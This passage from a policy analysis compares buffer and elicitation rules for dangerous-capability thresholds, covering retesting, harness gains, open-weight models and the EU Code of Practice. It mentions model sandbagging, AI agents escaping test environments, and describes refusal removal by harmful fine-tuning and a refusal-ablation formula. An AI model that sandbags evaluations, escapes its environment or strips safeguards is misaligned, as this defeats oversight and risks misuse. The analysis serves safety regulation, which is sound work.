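in about 95% of cases. For a model that gets half the questions right, that is 14 percentage points with 100 questions and 4.4 points with 1,000. On the smaller test, a developer could understate its score by ten points and the institute often couldn't prove it, which would use up two-thirds of a 15-point buffer. Using the same questions reduces the noise, and so does a longer test.

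Under an elicitation rule, the institute can show that the developer's E was too low by replicating the elicitation and getting a higher score. An equal or lower score proves little, especially if the institute's training software is weaker than the developer's. The institute would do better to send staff to work on the developer's own system, which would also avoid making another copy of a dangerous model.

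The law could use the higher of the two scores. The regulator would not have to prove that the developer had tested badly on purpose, and weak testing would help the developer only when the institute didn't repeat the work or failed in the same way. The institute could concentrate its retests on models that the developer placed just below the red line, and on a random selection of the others so that no developer could count on avoiding a retest.

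This takes people who are hard for regulators to hire. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had chaired the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They cited AISI as an example because it had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying much more than governments usually do. A small institute could repeat a prescribed test on every model that comes to market. Repeating a worst-case elicitation like the one on gpt-oss costs far more, so the institute could afford it for only a few models.

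Neither kind of replication can confirm that a rule protects the public, because neither the institute nor the developer can observe the ceiling. The institute can find out when a rule has failed by returning to models that passed and recording the best result anyone has since got from them. Measure 3.5 of the Code supports this by requiring developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than a reference model. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

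## Which rule copes better with techniques invented after the test?

A test result describes a model together with the techniques available at the time of the test. After a developer finishes training the model, people keep improving the prompts, tools and scaffolding around it, and anyone with enough access can train it further. The result therefore goes out of date even if the model's parameters never change.

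The later ceiling F rises above the present ceiling C. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that policy may need to anticipate what later enhancements will add.

### How much do unchanged models gain?

Several experiments kept a model fixed and changed only its harness. In *SIA* (2026), an AI agent rewrote the harness for gpt-oss-120b nine months after OpenAI released the model. *Self-Harness* (2026) also kept the tools and budget fixed, and improved performance on all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tried. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) applied a harness developed on other work, unchanged, to PostTrainBench, which tests how well a model can train other models. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) gave a coding model new tools after its training ended.

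| Source | Model | Task | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SIA* | gpt-oss-120b | Law | 13.5% | 50.0% |
| *Self-Harness* | GLM-5 | AppWorld, using simulated apps | 44.4% | 85.0% |
| *Sage-Evolve-Preview* | GLM-5.2 | Training other models | 30.3 | 37.2 |
| *Sage-Evolve-Preview* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Training other models | 35.7 | 42.3 |
| *Training the Whole Agent* | A coding model | Software engineering | 52.2% | 54.2% |

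None of these tests measures a dangerous capability, and the biggest gains probably overstate what later techniques would add to a well-tested model. *SIA* measured its 36.5-point gain on a law test against the score from a first-draft harness. The best earlier result on that test was 45.0%, only five points below the new score. A careful developer could have achieved much of the gain at the time of the test, so it reflects the elicitation gap more than later progress.

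*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gives another reason to expect smaller gains. It found that adding hand-designed structure, such as separate planners and teams of workers, to an already capable coding agent often made the results worse. It suggests this is because developers now train models to plan and recover from mistakes, which the harness used to do for them. *MemoHarness* (2026) found that improving the harness helped most on long, multi-step tasks and did little on a coding test where the model already scored above 90%.

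A better harness can also let a model do the same work in fewer steps. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that a new harness raised the model Kimi K3's score on planning tasks by only about five points, with no estimate of the noise, but cut the average number of steps by more than half. An attacker with a fixed budget could then make roughly twice as many attempts.

Old models can even become more capable when new ones are released. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. Its score rose by 0.17 with scaffolds it wrote itself and by up to 0.31 with scaffolds written by stronger models. So a model that passed its test in January may become more dangerous in June because a better model has come out, even if no human has invented a new technique.

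These experiments compare techniques rather than dates, so they don't give a monthly rate of improvement. The closest figure is an informal estimate in Anthropic's October 2024 policy that post-training enhancements increase effective compute threefold per year. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post that quotes the estimate, suggests that it is too high. On a test where ten times the compute adds 20 points, a threefold increase per year adds 9.5 points a year, or about 0.8 a month.

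### Steady gains and sudden ones

A regulator can plan for steady improvement if it knows the rate. It can't plan in the same way for a single advance that adds a lot at once. If enhancements add v points a month, and an unexpected advance adds a further J points, then after t months

F − C = v × t + J.

Reasoning training is the obvious example of a large J. In 2023, people got models to reason step by step mainly by asking them to. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The new method was a form of post-training, so developers could apply it to models that had already finished their main training. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar when it fine-tuned other companies' open models on the output of its own reasoning model.

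Stelling and colleagues point out that enhancements scale much further with reasoning models, because users can often get more capability by using more computation on each answer. So v may have gone up too. Someone who based a buffer on the prompting tricks of 2023 would have had no reason to allow for either change.

Anthropic's 2025 policy left surprising advances out of its assessment. That is reasonable, because a company can't forecast surprises, but it means that passing the assessment gives no protection against another unexpected advance like reasoning training.

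### How long does each rule leave?

Suppose that the ceiling rises by one point a month and nothing sudden happens. A model then reaches the red line after

(R − C) / v

months. As before, the red line is at 70 and the buffer is 15 points, so the buffer rule's trigger is 55.

A model that scores just below 55 on an ordinary test that missed 12 points has a present ceiling just below 67, and it crosses the red line after about three months. A model with an elicited score just below 70, on a test that missed only two points, has a present ceiling just below 72. It had therefore already crossed the red line when the developer ran the test, yet the elicitation rule still imposes no duties.

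The better test gives the worse protection here, because it has no room built in. Under the elicitation rule, a model can pass with any score below 70, however close, and even a perfect test would leave such a model almost no time. The buffer rule starts with 15 points of room, but the elicitation gap uses some of it up before the first month begins:

| Points that the ordinary test missed | Present ceiling of a model just below 55 | Months until it reaches 70 |
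|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 15 |
| 5 | 60 | 10 |
| 12 | 67 | 3 |
| 15 | 70 | 0 |
| 20 | 75 | Already past it |

With these numbers, the buffer copes better with later techniques as long as the test missed fewer than 15 points. A sudden advance would change the table substantially. If a new training method added ten points in the first month, every model hiding five points or more would cross the threshold at once.

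Elicitation does have the advantage of showing the regulator roughly how much time is left. The models in the table all have the same ordinary score, whether they have 15 months left or none. But if two models have elicited scores of 60 and 69, and the test missed two points in each case, the first has about eight months left and the second has already crossed the threshold.

### Retesting

The usual remedy for an ageing result is to test again. If the tests are T months apart and the ordinary test misses g points, the buffer prevents any unguarded crossing as long as

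b ≥ g + v × T.

This rule adds the elicitation gap to the rule behind Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. With a 15-point buffer and a 12-point gap, retesting every three months is enough. If the model is retested every six months, it spends three months above the red line without the duties. Under the elicitation rule, a model that scores just below 70 spends the whole interval between tests above the line, so more frequent retesting shortens that period but can't prevent it.

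The retest has to use current techniques, because an unchanged model in an unchanged harness will get the same score again, apart from chance. This is a problem for the buffer rule. A regulator who prescribes the harness so that outsiders can check the score also fixes the techniques used in the test. To keep up, the regulator would have to issue a new harness every few months and accept that a score of 55 no longer means quite what it did.

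Anthropic's first policy required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and another every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Only the three-month rule addresses test results going out of date, since a finished model never reaches the compute trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months. Its teams had found that the three-month schedule made them prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods.

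That is a fair reason. At one point a month, waiting three more months loses three points, so the change is worthwhile if the extra time lets testers recover more than three points they would otherwise have missed. But Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in the same revision. At its estimate of a threefold gain per year, enhancements would add a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Training between tests could have reduced the old buffer to as little as 1.5, which would just have covered three months of enhancements but not six.

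*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises the wording of the six-month rule more than the length of the interval. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and to start a full assessment if they had. An Anthropic employee replied that this amounts to a full assessment at least every six months, but the discussion under the post points out that the gap could be longer. If the company checks every two months, it could check at five and a half months, find that nothing is due, and not check again until seven and a half. The post accepts six months for now, but expresses unease about relying on a result that old once models are close to dangerous and progress is faster. It would then prefer tests of the final model just before release, though it acknowledges that these delay the release and tempt developers to rush.

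Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish the testing and the decision within about a month of a trigger, so a regulator couldn't sensibly demand worst-case elicitation every few weeks. It makes more sense to schedule each test according to the last result, and to retest models near the threshold sooner. Under the same policy, if a model came out just below a threshold, the company could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place.

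Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public. It also promises extra reports between these dates when it has new and more capable models, but not when techniques for old models improve.

### When the EU Code requires an update

The EU Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* combines a calendar with a list of events. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model. The examples of such grounds include:

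- one of the conditions that the developer listed in advance under Measure 7.2, as ones that would defeat its case, has come about;
- the model's capabilities have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer;
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
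- new developments suggest that the original tests were materially inaccurate, or offer much better ways of testing.

This covers most of what can go wrong with an old result, including techniques that outsiders invent. The developer must repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. A developer that improves its own model must finish the update before it offers the improved version. If somebody else made the improvement, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update, and a developer that doesn't look for new techniques may become aware late. The Code requires it to monitor the model after release, and suggests methods such as checking public leaderboards and watching software repositories.

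A developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to or safer than a reference model. A developer might claim the first exception for any model that it hasn't retrained. That reading would defeat the purpose of the updates and fits badly with Measure 7.6, under which new tools and extra computation can change a model's capabilities. The AI Office should explicitly rule it out.

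Older models are a bigger gap, because the six-month duty covers only a developer's most capable models and may lapse for an old one once several better ones are on the market. But new models can write better scaffolds for old ones, so the schedule may end just as the old model starts to gain capability. After that, only the list of events applies, which depends on somebody noticing the event.

The experts who chaired the drafting doubted that the Commission would notice new techniques. In their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following frontier developments, and urged it to set up a technical foresight unit. Such a unit could order retests of every model near the red line as soon as a technique like reasoning training appeared, without waiting for each developer to recognise its importance. Retests would be most useful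 for models that the developer can still restrict or withdraw, which excludes those whose weights it has published.

### Can a buffer cover techniques that nobody knows about?

It can, up to its size, and this is the best argument for having one.

Without good elicitation, nobody knows how much of the buffer is left. Steady gains from new techniques also use up even a buffer that starts out intact, so a buffer without retesting only postpones the problem.

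A buffer also has to be wide enough for the particular skill that improves. In *SIA*, the new harness added 36.5 points in law but barely helped make a piece of code run faster, while retraining the model cut that code's running time by 92%. So the right width also depends on whether the regulator wants to account for attackers who can retrain the model or only for those who can build software around it.

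### Does a state-of-the-art standard update itself?

The Code's elicitation rule requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. A developer testing a model in 2028 would have to use the methods of 2028, without any change to the law. For new tests, this is better than a fixed list of methods, which would be out of date within a year.

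But the standard only updates for models that somebody tests. If a developer cleared a model in January with the best methods available then, a better method in March raises the standard for the next model but doesn't change the January result. To affect models already in use, the standard needs a retesting date or an event that triggers retesting. No standard can require a method that doesn't exist yet, so even perfect compliance gives no protection against methods invented later. The Code addresses this separately by requiring a safety margin that accounts for later improvements.

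It can also be hard to say what the state of the art is. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harnesses, reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the harness. It concludes that a simple harness with well-chosen commands can do nearly as well as an elaborate one. A developer therefore can't show that it met the standard by using the newest or most complicated software. The best harness may also depend on the model. In *Training the Whole Agent*, new tools added 4.8 points to the score of a model trained while those tools were being developed, and 2.0 points to the score of a model trained with the old tools. A regulator would do better to require several different harnesses, including the one the developer uses in its own products, and to count the highest score.

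Some of the best methods are secret. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that companies' own scores for recent Claude and Gemini models are 2 to 4 points higher than the best results with public software, and attributes the gap to choices in scaffolding and computation. A smaller developer can't use methods it has never seen, and a court would be unlikely to blame it for leaving them out of its tests. In practice, its state of the art would be whatever competitors had published, and an attacker who stole or rediscovered a better method would start with an advantage over the test.

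## Which rule works for open-weight models?

Retesting an old model helps only if someone can act on the result. A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can add filters, restrict access or take the model down. Once it has published a model's weights, it has no control over other people's copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have recalled the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

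Publishing a model's weights also lets users remove most of its safeguards. Users who run the model themselves can switch off its filters and train away its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. One skilled person can do this and upload the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

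Researchers are trying to build models that resist this kind of retraining. Casper and colleagues report that the best of these defences hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside testers attack them. An attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that held for thousands of steps.

Any realistic test of an open model should therefore include fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to consider malicious fine-tuning. The case is less clear for closed models, because most attackers can't reach the weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack through OpenAI's service that cost less than 20 cents, but OpenAI can monitor or close that service.

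A retest after publication can still warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model. It can also give hosting sites a reason to remove the files. Removal makes the model harder to find, but people can keep using existing copies.

### A buffer for the model's useful life

A closed model's buffer has to last until the next test. For a published model, the interval T between tests gives way to L, the time during which attackers would still choose that model:

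b ≥ g + v × L

Again, g is what the test missed, and v is the monthly gain from new techniques. If g is 12 points, v is one point a month and the model stays useful for two years, the buffer must be 36 points. With the red line at 70, the trigger falls to 34. Better elicitation might cut g to 2, but later techniques would still add 24 points, which the elicitation rule does not account for.

L ends when attackers can get another published model that is at least as capable and as cheap to run, even though the original files may last forever. If that happens after six months, a buffer of 18 points is enough. The law affects how long this takes. If it stops everyone from publishing models above the trigger, the best model below the trigger remains the best one available, and attackers may keep improving it for years. A rule that developers everywhere obey would therefore need a wider buffer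 than one that foreign developers ignore.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, gives a separate reason for a lower trigger. It argues that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because monitoring and access controls reduce some of the risk from a closed model. This is an argument for lowering R, and a regulator should keep it separate from the buffer. Otherwise, a margin meant for later techniques may already be used up compensating for missing safeguards.

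### What refusals hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more an open-weight model will do once its refusals are removed. They tested Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

They removed the refusals in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, which took at most 24 training steps. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction, r, associated with refusing. They then altered each weight matrix W that could write in this direction:

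W′ = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

This subtracts the part of the matrix's output that lies along r and leaves the rest alone.

A public test made of real weapons questions and their answers would itself be dangerous, so Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied two safer measures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related science and computing that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing, from a new set of 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

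The table gives the biology results. The last three columns show products of the study's rounded figures, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Capability as released | After harmful fine-tuning | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 1 | 33 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 2 | 47 | 56 |
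| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 0 | 53 | 73 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 15 | 64 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 3 | 68 | No result |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 84% | 21% | 18 | 77 | 82 |

As released, the largest Llama model scored 3 and the smallest scored 1, although the largest had far more knowledge. A buffer applied to these scores would treat the two models as nearly equal. After fine-tuning removed their refusals, they scored 68 and 33. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy in any of the Llama models, so their safety training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

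Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between the released and stripped versions widens as models grow, but the trend is irregular. With fine-tuning, the gap was 53 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 49 for the 70-billion-parameter one, because the larger model refused less before fine-tuning. The capability that remains once refusals are removed rises more steadily with model size, and it is what matters to an attacker.

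People can remove refusals by accident too. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86%.

These tests removed refusals but added no skill, so a determined attacker could probably do better. But guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and the product assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. The models also date from 2024. On a machine with eight high-end processors, the toolkit can remove refusals from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines published in July 2026, has 975 billion, according to software developer and blogger Willison (2026, *Inkling*). *TamperBench* (2026) is a newer framework for testing models under fine-tuning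 and other tampering.

### Judging what a release adds

A regulator could also ask how much a new model adds to what attackers already have. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, blocking the new one keeps it from other users without reducing what attackers can do. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after publication.

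Wallace and colleagues compared their maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The tuned model roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek at debugging published protocols. On the long-form threat questions, its differences from all three were within the noise. It clearly beat all three at debugging unpublished protocols, and on SecureBio's tests it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

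The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst case. As a partial check, they tested Perplexity's Deep Research, which was apparently built by adding browsing to DeepSeek R1.

For gpt-oss, the shortcut erred on the cautious side. Suppose a rival model scores 60 as released and would score 66 after fine-tuning. A new model that scores 68 after fine-tuning appears to add eight points but really adds two. The next developer could make the opposite mistake by comparing its own model's as-released score of 64 with the new model's fine-tuned score of 68. Its model would seem to add nothing, even if fine-tuning could raise its score to 72. A law based on added risk must therefore require the same elicitation for both models. A public institute could test the reference model once for everyone, so each developer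 wouldn't have to pay for two worst-case tests.

Even a fair comparison lets small increases add up. If the best open model scores 60 and the law allows each release to add up to three points, four successive releases can score 63, 66, 69 and 72. All four pass, even though the last exceeds the red line of 70. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk. The simplest solution is to keep R as a limit that no comparison can override.

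The argument from added risk is most persuasive when somebody has already published a model that scores 75, because blocking another that scores 74 would then prevent little harm. But models with the same score aren't always equally dangerous. Wallace and colleagues point out that models may differ in how easily people can fine-tune and run them, or in how often they hallucinate. A small model puts the capability within reach of many more people than a huge one with the same score.

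Closed models are a weaker baseline than open ones because their developers can tighten access later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* nevertheless uses them to decide how much testing an open model needs. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below that level. This works only while the best closed models are themselves below the red line.

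Open models are not far behind the frontier. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, citing estimates from 2024 and 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it at only several months. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology by July 2025. If open models followed 6 to 12 months later, they would have reached that level between January and July 2026, while still behind the frontier. This inference is rough because the estimates are for general capability, and the lag in biology or hacking may differ. An Epoch AI report from 2024, which *TamperBench* cites, found lags of 5 to 22 months on benchmarks.

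### Who runs the tests, and who pays?

Developers of open models have published very few worst-case tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing its models, the gpt-oss family, after adversarial fine-tuning. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. The survey predates 2026 releases such as Kimi K3, MiMo-V2.6 and Muse Glimmer.

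Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, broader access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework that Z.AI co-wrote calls tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step, but Z.AI's account of GLM-5.3 doesn't mention any. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also favours staged release and robust safety testing. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company held back the weights of a smaller version of its model, Inkling, until it had finished testing. But Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers.

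Cost is one obstacle to worst-case elicitation. A $3 million test adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $300 million to train, but 60% to the cost of one that took $5 million. There is also no agreed shortlist of attacks to try. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, training method, length and learning rate (how strongly each step changes the model), so trying every combination is too expensive.

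The buffer rule's prescribed test is much cheaper than worst-case elicitation, even if the developer has to remove the model's refusals first. The developer could adapt Dombrowski and colleagues' public software to do this. But the test is cheaper because it leaves out the search for further capability, so the buffer has to be wide enough to cover what that search would have found.

Public testing would help small developers most. An institute could build the training software and collect the hazardous biology data once, then use them on every model. Developers of open models would have little reason to refuse access, since they plan to publish the weights anyway. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, suggests that specialist security agencies could work with AI institutes on the evaluations and share what they know about threats. The law would need to set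 the institute a deadline, because a small company may not survive months of waiting for a test.

Staged release can also improve the evidence. If a developer first offers the model through its own service for six months, outsiders will find better prompts and tools while the developer can still decide against publishing the weights. This reveals some capability gains that would otherwise have been discovered only after publication. Outsiders can't freely retrain the weights during that period, though, so the developer or an institute still has to test the effects of fine-tuning.

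### Responsibility for later versions

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss left out people who might modify the model after its release, such as the biology start-up in METR's example. If the start-up spends $50 million retraining the model for legitimate drug research and publishes the result, an attacker with $5 million can start from the retrained version.

Raising the original developer's test budget to $55 million would be a poor solution, because most developers couldn't afford the test and the budget might exceed the cost of building a dangerous model from scratch. The start-up is better placed to test its own version, because it knows what data it used and can still decide not to publish.

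European rules already move in this direction. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that somebody who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A threshold based only on spending would miss many modifications, including the removal of guardrails, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out takes too little computation to reach any significant threshold. This gap is acceptable if the original developer's test already covered such modifications. The threshold would also spare a hobbyist who accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it to a regional language.

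A series of medium-sized modifications is harder to deal with. Suppose five groups each spend $4 million on further training, each building on the previous group's published version. None reaches a $10 million threshold like the one in California's vetoed bill, but the fifth version contains $20 million of extra training that nobody has tested. A limit on total spending since the last worst-case test would catch this, if whoever takes the total past the limit has to run a new test.

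That requires knowing which model came from which. Casper and colleagues report that tracing the ancestry of the models on Hugging Face, a large hosting site, would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. Those methods also don't handle models merged from several parents. Hosting sites could require uploaders to declare a model's history, which would work for an honest start-up but not for a criminal. The original test has to account for what a criminal could do within the budget the test assumes.

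### Would a long-lived buffer bar useful models?

With the trigger at 34, the law would cover the harmless model B and many weaker models. If the law requires withholding the weights, the losses are considerable. Safety researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run an open model on their own premises, and communities can adapt one to languages that large companies neglect. Defenders can use open models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

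*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that in 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommended against restricting open-weight models. The agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor these models and act as they improved. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but OpenAI has since begun treating some of its models as High capability in biology, so a regulator would need to reconsider the question.

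One reply to the objection is that the buffer applies to dangerous skills, not general usefulness. A developer can try to keep its model's score on dangerous skills low by filtering hazardous material out of the data before the main training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to learning about biological hazards through fine-tuning than methods applied after training did. According to Casper and colleagues, one recent filtering method took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

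Filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it in a textbook or a search result. In hacking, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so removing it would also make the model less useful for defence.

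Another reply is that crossing the trigger need not mean a ban. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has a middle category in which developers release a model in stages or only to approved users. CFG expects that some future weights may be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Restricting access this way preserves much of the research value, but a single leak could make the weights public.

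The red line may also move while the model is in use. The framework treats society's defences, such as mandatory checks on orders for DNA, as part of what determines a safe threshold. If better defences raise R by r points a month, the buffer only has to cover

g + (v − r) × L.

With r at half a point, the earlier 36-point buffer shrinks to 24. A regulator would need evidence that the defences were improving before it relied on the smaller buffer, because a published model will remain available even if they are not.

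*Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer can't take back a model it was wrong to publish, but it can still publish one it was wrong to withhold. This is a good reason to wait a few months if further testing is likely to settle whether a model is safe to publish. It is a weaker reason for a 36-point buffer, which would block many models that nobody could make dangerous.

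## Can a law use both?

A law can demand the better test and still leave room for what that test misses. Developers would carry out worst-case elicitation, and the duties would begin at an elicited score a little below the red line:

E ≥ R − w

The residual margin w has to cover only F − E, the gap that remains after elicitation, so it can be smaller than a buffer on the ordinary score.

### What a small margin achieves

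With the red line at 70 and a margin of 12, the duties begin at an elicited score of 58. They apply to model A, which scored 60 and later reaches 72, but not to model B, which scored 57 and never exceeds 60. Any margin from 10 points to just under 13 would give the same result. But A and B scored only three points apart, and chance alone can produce a 4.4-point difference between two runs of a 1,000-question test, so a real regulator would sometimes misjudge models this close together.

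The margin also gives the regulator time. If a model scores just below 58 on a test that understates its capability by two points, its current ceiling is just below 60. If that ceiling rises one point a month, the model will cross the red line after about ten months. A retest after six months leaves four points of the margin for a sudden advance.

The rule fails if the advance is larger. Suppose a model has an elicited score of 57 and a later ceiling of 75. The duties don't apply to it, yet it ends up five points above the red line. A margin of 13 would cover it, but would also cover B, which has the same elicited score. The regulator's options depend on the source of the 18-point gap. If the model was sandbagging, its present ceiling might already have been 73, and better elicitation could have found that. If somebody invented a new training method in the third month, only a retest would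 help.

Open-weight models need a much wider margin. With two points missed and two years of useful life, w is 26, so the duties begin at 44 and cover B again.

### The EU's version has no numbers

The EU's Code of Practice already joins a margin to an elicitation requirement. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's text tells developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and take into account:

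- changes in the sources of risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments;
- safeguards that people might circumvent, switch off or subvert.

Later improvements are F − C and under-elicitation is C − E, so this margin covers everything that w does. It also covers safeguard failures, which the five quantities leave out because they describe only the model. The reference to past accuracy is promising, but a developer can follow it properly only if someone records what people later get out of models that passed their tests.

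Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, for example by fine-tuning or by adapting the scaffolding and the computation per answer. Developers must at least match the skill of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios, and they must match the tools and scaffolding that the model is likely to have in real products.

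This is less than maximal elicitation. The Code defines elicitation as work towards measuring the capabilities that people can "likely" attain, and it does not specify the adversary's budget. A developer whose scenario features a lone amateur has less to match than one whose scenario features a well-funded group, although the general state-of-the-art requirement limits the difference. The drafters could have been more exact, as they were for the separate purpose of protecting models against theft, where the Code describes outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

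The Code also differs from a fixed buffer because developers choose their own tiers and margins, and can state their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach different decisions without either breaking a rule. A regulator can't calculate a cutoff by subtracting a margin from a threshold, because the Code sets no number for the margin and each company chooses its own threshold. Developers must, however, report details of their margins to the AI Office, and compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model is fully elicited.

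One provision, Measure 4.2, does work a little like an early trigger. It requires developers to act when they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, as well as once they are. The action can include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

Developers can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta said it would, but they still have to comply with the AI Act. CSET (2025) says that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. However, Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* reports that following the Code does not by itself guarantee compliance. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission also uses the Code when judging the alternatives of companies that don't sign. The margin and the elicitation standard can therefore influence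 those companies too, although they may argue for a different method.

### What the Commission has done with it

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Their safety questions concerned security, external evaluations and monitoring after release.

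In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said that investigations were possible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that asks for more, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter objects that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. That objection applies directly to a margin that each developer chooses.

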